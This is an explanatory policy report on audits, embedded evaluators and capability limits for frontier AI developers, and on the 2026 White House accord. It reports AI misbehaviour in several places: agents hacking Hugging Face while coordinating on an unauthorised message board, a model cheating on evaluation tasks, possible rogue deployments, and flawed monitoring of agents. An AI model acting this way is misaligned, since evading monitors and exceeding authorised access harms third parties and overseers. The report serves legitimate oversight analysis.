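# Would private AI developers accept outside audits and limits on what they build, and what would make them?

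## What audits and limits ask of a company

Frontier AI developers train AI models that are among the most capable of the day. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, all private in the sense that no government owns them. For most of their history, they have decided what to build, how to test it and how much to tell the public. Two kinds of outside control, audits and capability limits, would change that. In an audit, outsiders check a company's claims about the safety of its systems and how the company actually works. Under a capability limit, a company must hold back, or never train, any model that would pass a set threshold.

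Policy papers have long discussed both ideas, and in 2026 auditing, at least, entered ordinary politics. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that in September executives of those five companies and of the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Nearly 30 countries back a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The companies' pledge is too general to establish how much the outsiders may examine or who can dismiss them.

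### Evaluations, audits and inspections

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator gives the model questions or scenarios, such as a practice network to break into, and analyses the responses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with using evaluations to find safety problems that developers fixed before release. But the evidence from evaluations is narrow. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to know whether such results hold outside the test settings.

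An audit covers the company as well as its models. The auditor uses nonpublic information to check claims and practices against a stated standard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did something like this when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits in the field, at the lowest level of their scale. They want auditors to look at whole companies because a developer may guard its flagship product well but neglect an internal tool with wider permissions. It may also secure its public service but leave exposed the servers that hold its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. In both cases, a clean report on the flagship would be accurate but give a misleading picture of the company.

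Inspectors act under a law or treaty, so a company cannot simply decline an inspection. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies and can discipline them. Arms-control agreements have gone further and let rival states inspect each other's missile facilities. No treaty yet gives inspectors the right to enter a frontier developer's premises.

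Most outside checks of AI companies are done under contract with the developer, which can therefore influence their timing, their scope and what the evaluator publishes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on two laws about AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that an evaluator has a conflict of interest when it signs a contract with the company it evaluates. Embedded evaluators see much more, because the developer gives them what GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls employee-like access, but so far they too have needed an invitation. A legislature can make audits compulsory, which brings them fairly close to inspections. Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

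### Limits on training, internal use and release

A capability limit stops or delays a model above a set level of capability or computing power, and it can apply to training, internal use or release. A limit on training forbids the company to create the model, for example by capping the computation used in one training run. A limit on internal use lets the company finish training but bars its own engineers and automated systems from using the model until some condition is met. A limit on release lets the company use the model in-house but not sell or publish it.

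A release limit costs the company sales, but the company can still use the model to write code and speed up research. This is also the easiest limit to check, because anyone can see a product on the market. Outsiders may not see a breach of a limit on internal use, and Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. Under a training limit, the company loses both the sales and the research help. To check compliance, an auditor needs a systematic record of how the company used its computing power, which Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting. They concede that nobody yet finds this easy to do well.

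### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, the lead author, is a former OpenAI policy chief who founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to press for independent audits of the top laboratories (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which adds to the access given at the level below. In the table, API access means sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, much as a paying customer does, and a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe.

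| Level | Access | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | API access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; some interviews | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Undisclosed systems; practice that departs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment |
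| AAL-2, moderate (months) | Partial view of the model's internals; unredacted safety cases; samples of training logs; computing records; staff across several functions | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; whether the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high (several years) | Full view of all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware |
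| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; hardware checks; short-notice visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that no designer of the checks foresaw |

The big step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where the auditor stops assuming that the company's errors are honest and starts trying to catch lies. Even an AAL-3 audit would not satisfy a very suspicious party when the stakes are highest. Brundage and colleagues therefore describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade", intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

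In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable at once and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4, which they called infeasible for the time being, in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. These dates are guesses, and several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research. Still, the ordering seems right, which is awkward for anyone who wants an international regime quickly, because nobody can yet perform the kind of audit that such a regime would need most.

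The cost estimates are just as rough. They are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. No company that can afford to train a frontier model would refuse an audit because of the fee.

### How an international rule reaches a private firm

Treaties bind states, so an AI agreement between the United States and China would not directly bind a company in San Francisco. The governments first agree on a text and ratify it. The company's home state, meaning the country whose law binds the company and which would answer for it under the treaty, then usually passes a statute that turns the treaty's terms into domestic duties, such as reporting training runs above a threshold or admitting inspectors. An agency writes the detailed rules. Only then can an inspector rely on a law that the company must obey. If the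 company breaks that law, it faces a fine or a court order, and its government has to explain itself to the other parties to the treaty.

A statute does not need the company's consent, but the company can lobby the negotiators, then the legislators, then the agency. Determined opposition at any of these steps can weaken the rule or stop it, and the company may be the only party that knows in detail what an inspection of its data centres would involve. It also matters who inspects, and proposals differ. Brundage and colleagues doubt that competing governments would grant each other deep access and suggest independent auditors as intermediaries, while other proposals would set up an international agency.

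### Consent, compliance and candour

A company consents when it agrees to a rule. It complies when it does what the rule requires, and it is candid when it shows the checker everything relevant, including things the checker did not know to ask for. The signatories of the White House document consented in September 2026. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The statement was less firm about a review by an independent board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by 31 January 2027. A company that hires its auditor on time has complied with that item, but it is not being candid if it hides an embarrassing incident report from the auditor.

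Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a conversation for the website Lawfare, discussed this kind of deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines recognised emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. An AI developer could similarly give evaluators a better-behaved version of a model than the one its customers or staff use. An AAL-2 auditor would check for that substitution, but not for a second system that the company never mentioned. Some remedies need no new technology. Auditors can select logs at random, governments can pay whistleblowers, and if a company refuses a request without explanation, an auditor can assume the worst and say so in the report, as financial auditors do.

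### Four reasons to refuse

The most familiar worry is trade secrets, since laboratories differ largely in their training methods and data. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on audits under the EU's AI Act, mentions companies' fear of sharing them and recommends non-disclosure clauses. Companies already share confidential records with financial auditors and possible buyers under similar terms, sometimes through "clean teams" whose members can see the material but take no part in decisions where it would give them an advantage. AI adds a difficulty because qualified auditors are few, and if rival developers share one, what the auditor learns about one company's methods may influence what it tells another. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also questions whether, without help from the law, laboratories could hold outsiders to protective measures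 as firmly as they hold their own employees.

Even honest outsiders are a security risk, because every extra account, laptop or visitor gives a thief or saboteur another way in. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. The damage could go well beyond lost profit, since someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Secure rooms and devices under the company's control reduce the danger. Technical methods that would let an auditor test a model without seeing its secrets are less mature. One such system has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

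Companies also fear legal exposure from audits, even when the auditor is honest. A written finding that a safeguard was weak could be used in a lawsuit as proof that the company knew about the weakness. Giving an auditor access can itself break the law, for instance if export controls forbid showing certain information to foreign nationals or privacy law protects the training data. A favorable audit can help a company in court by showing that it took reasonable care, but the company has to grant access before it knows what the auditor will find.

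Audits and limits can also delay a company while its rivals continue. An AAL-1 audit lasts weeks but may cause hardly any delay if the company plans for it. A limit on training or release could delay a company by many months, during which competitors win customers and build their next models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of this problem for audits, where responsible developers bear costs that others avoid. The problem is much more severe with capability limits.

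### A simple condition for acceptance

Companies can also gain from audits. *Auditing of AI* (2024) treats audits as a way to manage financial and reputational risk, and cites Clearview AI, a facial-recognition firm whose settlement banned it from selling its technology to private companies in the US. An audited developer may find it easier to win government contracts, buy insurance or reassure a bank. These gains depend on having such customers, so a laboratory that sells nothing yet would see few of them.

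It helps to put the gains and losses into one inequality. A company that refuses expects to lose *pP*, the chance of punishment times its size. A company that accepts gains some benefits, pays the direct cost, runs a risk of leaks and loses ground to any rival outside the rule. So it accepts when

*pP + B > c + qS + D(1 − r)*

The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the parts interact.

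| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that refusal brings punishment | 0.2 |
| *P* | Loss from that punishment | $1,000 million |
| *B* | Benefits of accepting | $100 million |
| *c* | Direct cost | $20 million |
| *q* | Chance of a leak | 0.01 |
| *S* | Value of the secrets | $5,000 million |
| *D* | Cost of delay if the rule binds no rival | $400 million |
| *r* | Share of rivals under the same rule | 0, then 0.75 |

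The left side is 200 + 100, or $300 million. If the rule binds no rivals, the right side is 20 + 50 + 400, or $470 million, and the company refuses. If it binds three-quarters of them, the cost of delay falls to $100 million, the right side falls to $170 million, and the company accepts. The two sides are equal at *r* = 0.425, and the company accepts above that point.

Perfect security, with *q* at zero, removes only $50 million from the right side, and the company still refuses if the rule covers no rival. Tougher enforcement would be enough by itself, but only if *p* rose from 0.2 to above 0.37. If the demand is instead for an audit that causes little delay, with *D* at $20 million, the right side is at most $90 million. The company then accepts with no rival under the rule and, narrowly, even with no threat of punishment. On these figures, a company could welcome auditors and fight a capability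 limit without inconsistency.

The inequality has no separate term for legal exposure, so a company that feared it would add the expected cost to *c*. The inequality also counts every rival equally in *r*, although one strong competitor outside the rule may worry a company more than several weak ones. The relevant *r* is the share of rivals that the company *believes* the rule will hold back. If it suspects them of cheating, its *r* is low whatever the treaty requires, so it might want strict audits of its rivals before it accepts a limit.

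The inequality leaves out much of what motivates real companies. Founders who think their own laboratory is the safest developer may refuse to slow down almost regardless of the incentives, and founders who fear a catastrophe may accept limits that no government has threatened to impose. Staff can resign or talk to the press. Reputation belongs partly in *B* and partly in *P*, but nobody can estimate its value with confidence, and a serious accident at one company can damage the reputation of all of them. The inequality also compares only honest acceptance with open refusal. A company could instead sign, collect the benefits and hide what it doesn't want to show, and the temptation to do so depends on whether the auditors work at a level that could catch it.

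## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators had few rights when they first tested frontier models. In March 2023 METR, then known as ARC Evals, published results on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The companies had supplied some non-public access and free computing, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that the procedures were informal and that it had no formal access commitments. Testing before release then became routine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a dozen exercises in partnership with developers up to September 2026, and OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes work by other groups on deception, hacking and laboratory biology.

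METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free use of the models. It has also tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company's involvement, which was possible because their Chinese developers let anyone download the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models.

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and described OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI had given METR API access to two versions of the model and let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it answers. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post (METR, 2026). Both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public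 information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as oversight the public could rely on.

Testing alone also might not show whether a model is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. METR was partly reassured because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI's staff were catching and reporting it. If a later model behaved better, it might be safer or it might have learned to evade detection, and METR saw no way to tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems.

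Some developers had already begun to give outside evaluators more access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025, it received the unredacted text and an internal critique, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

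METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, although no law required them to. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents in use inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. METR also stated at the top of the risk report that, except where the text said otherwise, no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a report's main finding has been removed.

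### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

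OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. After the researchers flagged gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, but they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The scope was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says it covered the events of 7 to 13 July, although Wijk and colleagues put the start at 26 June. Their report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for the one OpenAI published the same day.

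The researchers could not run the model mainly responsible. Readers commenting on the LessWrong forum under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* noted that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers had no access either. This suggests that employee-level access is not always enough, because an ordinary OpenAI researcher could not have tested the model. For serious incidents, METR has asked for more than employee-level access, with outside experts able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

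Three people could not read all the transcripts, so they gave much of the work to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The LessWrong readers also noted from the full report that OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of model output used in the investigation, and that most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack.

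OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to them had been removed. They also acknowledged that, while drafting, editing and redacting the report, they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

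The researchers complained about the data, got more of it and published a long, unflattering account, so one LessWrong reader went too far in concluding that nobody should call the report independent in any sense. But OpenAI could still influence the researchers without using any formal right, because it would decide whether they came back.

METR and Redwood were meanwhile trying out a deeper form of access at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each had one researcher there testing the internal system that monitors agents for misbehaviour. According to CNA, the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. They found faults in the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the faults that affected the safeguards in use, but they did not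 verify this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot. The public received a broad summary on 22 October, which OpenAI also had the right to redact. The researchers could not disclose redactions on their own authority in this pilot, though they expected more openness in future. They had not meant the pilot to give the public a full view of the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC story. These are normal terms for a security test, and OpenAI probably learned a good deal from it, but outsiders learn only that two competent people found problems and have to take OpenAI's word that the problems are gone.

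### The fight over publication

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". Critics quote that phrase back at him in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out their own terms in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter later passed 200 signatures.

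The signatories asked that evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on what they find. They wanted each developer to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public. They also wanted evaluators to be able to describe their methods, access and contract terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. They asked developers not to retaliate, whether by suing or by cutting off funds. The letter's most demanding condition was that evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

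Even these signatories accepted that companies may redact a report to protect intellectual property, provided there is a time limit. The dispute was therefore over who decides what counts as intellectual property. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a new training method might make a model valuable but also teach it to deceive its overseers.

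Two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over publications. The companies worried that evaluators on their premises would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now works with both companies, so the second rule, if it took effect, must apply to individuals rather than whole organisations.

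The worry is reasonable, since evaluators can be attacked too. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But putting an observer in the room is a poor remedy, because an engineer who doubts a safety claim is unlikely to say so in front of a colleague who reports to management.

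Anthropic told Reuters that it was inaccurate to say it wanted significant control in all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In the summer pilot, however, METR and Redwood had agreed to terms that did not allow them to disclose this. Reuters also saw contract language, already in use at AI companies, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

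By 8 October Anthropic had become more open in the talks, according to one person familiar with them. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### The two agreements, term by term

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research laboratory that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. CNA and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported Anthropic's terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)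 quote OpenAI's post at length. Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's account of its terms.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo, for four months | CNA; Mowshowitz |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate task for each group | CNA; ITPro |
| Systems | Company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the task; no internal Slack | CNA; ITPro; Boise State Public Radio |
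| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo deals with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can ask for others | UA.News; Boise State Public Radio |
| Kept back | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | From Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds for technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property | CNA; Mother Jones |
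| Publication | No veto over findings; narrowly defined redactions | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | CNA; Mowshowitz |
| Disputes | METR may question a redaction publicly without revealing what it hid | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | CNA; Mowshowitz |

It is unclear whether METR may see the architecture of Anthropic's models. CNA says METR may not see it, while UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, says Anthropic may redact it. If METR can see the architecture but not publish it, METR can at least judge whether it matters to safety.

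The two agreements are closer on redactions than the criticism of OpenAI would suggest. They differ most in their rules about employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Apollo also works under an attestation rule. If an engineer tells its staff that a monitoring tool was off for a week, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

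The rule has a fair purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for office gossip. But it works badly with the approved list. Employees are most useful when they mention something the evaluator didn't know to look for, and a worried employee will hesitate to talk if the employer must be told about the conversation first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

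METR's terms at OpenAI are better than Apollo's in some respects. METR will study misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, pointed out a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that this is narrower than what METR had proposed. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own research staff, and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work.

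Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the September letter in a personal capacity. The terms his organisation accepted two months later fall well short of the access demanded in the letter. He is hard to blame, since no law gave Transluce a right to better terms.

OpenAI meets one of the letter's conditions better than Anthropic does, because it brought in several organisations at once. So far, Anthropic gives its highest level of access only to METR. It is developing two lower tiers, one for evaluators who see less than METR but can publish without approval, and one for narrow investigations that need Anthropic's approval before publication. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's promise not to veto publication therefore covers METR's work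 but not, for now, SecureBio's review of one of the gravest dangers. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

OpenAI defends the programme by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. These claims may be true, but Altman had promised something else. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

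The suspicion grew when OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three said they feared OpenAI was retreating from embedded evaluation, and Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI says it is building the programme up in stages. Boise State Public Radio's story gives no reason for the dismissals and does not show that OpenAI punished the three for helping outsiders. Even so, an employee deciding whether to speak frankly to an assessor would probably think of the dismissals.

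### Can six people audit an AI company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the internal documents, leaving some things unreviewed. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

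Small teams have a good record of finding faults. One METR employee found several in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, and two researchers found more at OpenAI in about 30 person-days. The Hugging Face investigation took 18 person-days on site. Six people working for a year would have about 1,300 person-days. On this evidence, METR's team will almost certainly find things that Anthropic missed.

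Showing that something did not happen is much harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents produce a million transcripts a year and that six people each read 50 a day, chosen at random. Over 220 working days they read 66,000, or 6.6 per cent. If one transcript in a thousand contains a certain kind of misbehaviour, the readers should see it about 66 times. If only five of the million contain it, they have a 29 per cent chance of seeing at least one. AI agents can read the rest, but Greenblatt's experience with them was not encouraging.

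Apollo will run into this problem at OpenAI, where it will assess four claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developers' intentions) during internal use. No sample can establish that claim. Apollo can better assess the claim that training did not reward subversion, because it can examine the training data and the records of how OpenAI intervened.

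Krell is right, then, about an audit of a whole company, but six people can audit particular claims, which is roughly what METR has done recently. On 20 October and 5 November it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research. With more staff METR could cover more, but it would still have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, so it would probably miss anything managers kept from them.

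### Access without authority

No statute forced either company to sign, but outside events influenced both. Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public. OpenAI linked its November programme to the White House accord, and California sued the company over its safety record in the same week. Mowshowitz wrote that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything, while ITPro thought that political pressure had forced it to act. Mowshowitz is right about the law, but OpenAI had many reasons to want good publicity about safety that month.

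Under this pressure, the companies let outsiders examine unreleased models, training records and internal monitoring, which had been largely closed to evaluators three years earlier. Anthropic also gave up its veto over METR's findings. This was a real concession, because ten days earlier it had sought strict editorial control.

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept the power to choose their evaluators and set the scope of the evaluations. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access. None of the reported terms lets an evaluator delay a training run or hold back a release, whatever it finds. The agreements are therefore weak evidence of whether the companies would accept a capability limit.

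In the reported talks, the companies argued far more about secrets than about money or delay, so the risk of a leak may matter much more to them than the invented figures in the earlier inequality implied. A company can also cite secrecy to hide an embarrassing finding, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether that is the real reason. METR's right to dispute redactions in public helps with this, though METR would be using it against a company whose invitation it needs.

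## The White House accord and American audit laws

The evaluator contracts bind only Anthropic and OpenAI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a broader pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

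The accord is about a page long and has four steps. First, the company sets up internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to enter computer systems without permission. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external assessor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

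Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designs an alarm to catch only crude attacks, an auditor can truthfully report that the alarm works. None of the four steps includes a check of whether the controls are strong enough, and none limits what a company may train, use or release.

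The accord has no legal force. As National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, it imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and creates no certification process. Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, points out that the text says companies "should" adopt the four layers of controls, although it also says that the signatories are committed to them. A company that broke its word would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. Displeasing him could be expensive for a company that wants federal contracts or, like Nvidia, needs export licences.

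### The December deadlines

The companies and the White House set dates for parts of the accord at their meeting on 3 December. The table combines the White House statement in CNA with further details from Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies are to do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
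| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for internal controls in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biology | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Aim only |
| None | Develop standards for auditing the controls | Acknowledged as important |

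Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due, and the standards for the audit itself have no due date. This may do little harm at first, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. But the auditor might be drawn into writing the standards and then have to judge the result.

The weakest promise concerns the board, whose members can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. If the committee meets by the end of January, it will probably have no finished audit to read. Even the most limited audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale takes weeks, and a company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day leaves only a month for the audit.

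The companies plan to coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry group. That could produce common standards quickly, and the engineers who know the systems best would help write them. It also means the audited companies will have a large say in what counts as passing an audit.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. One might hire a firm that helped to design the controls under review, or agree a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would probably bring her firm business. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm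 A-LIGN is open about this interest in his Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

Although they have an interest in the matter, price competition among auditors is a real danger when the client chooses the auditor and no rule sets a minimum standard. But accreditation could also favour large audit firms over small research groups such as METR, which know far more about how models misbehave. Desai accepts that an audit needs both kinds of expertise.

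Politics may also affect a company's choice of auditor. Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slower AI development. The accord doesn't exclude these groups, and OpenAI already counts its work with METR and three other assessors towards its commitments. A company that wanted to please the White House might still prefer an accounting firm.

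The accord sets no testing method and no definite terms for access. Bill Wright of Everpure, a data-storage company, said in MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that auditors need records of what data trained a model, how the model changed and what it did once deployed. Everpure would gain if companies stored more records, but without such records an auditor has to rely on what managers say.

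After a bad report, the board committee must make sure the company fixes the problem. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish the report, tell the government or delay a model in the meantime.

### What state law requires

Illinois answers several of these questions in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have also passed laws on frontier AI, but neither state requires developers to undergo audits.

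| Law | Who it covers | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an independent audit every year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
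| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | Meet the state's criteria and report every year | Loss of designation | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developers above the same revenue and computing thresholds as in Illinois | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |

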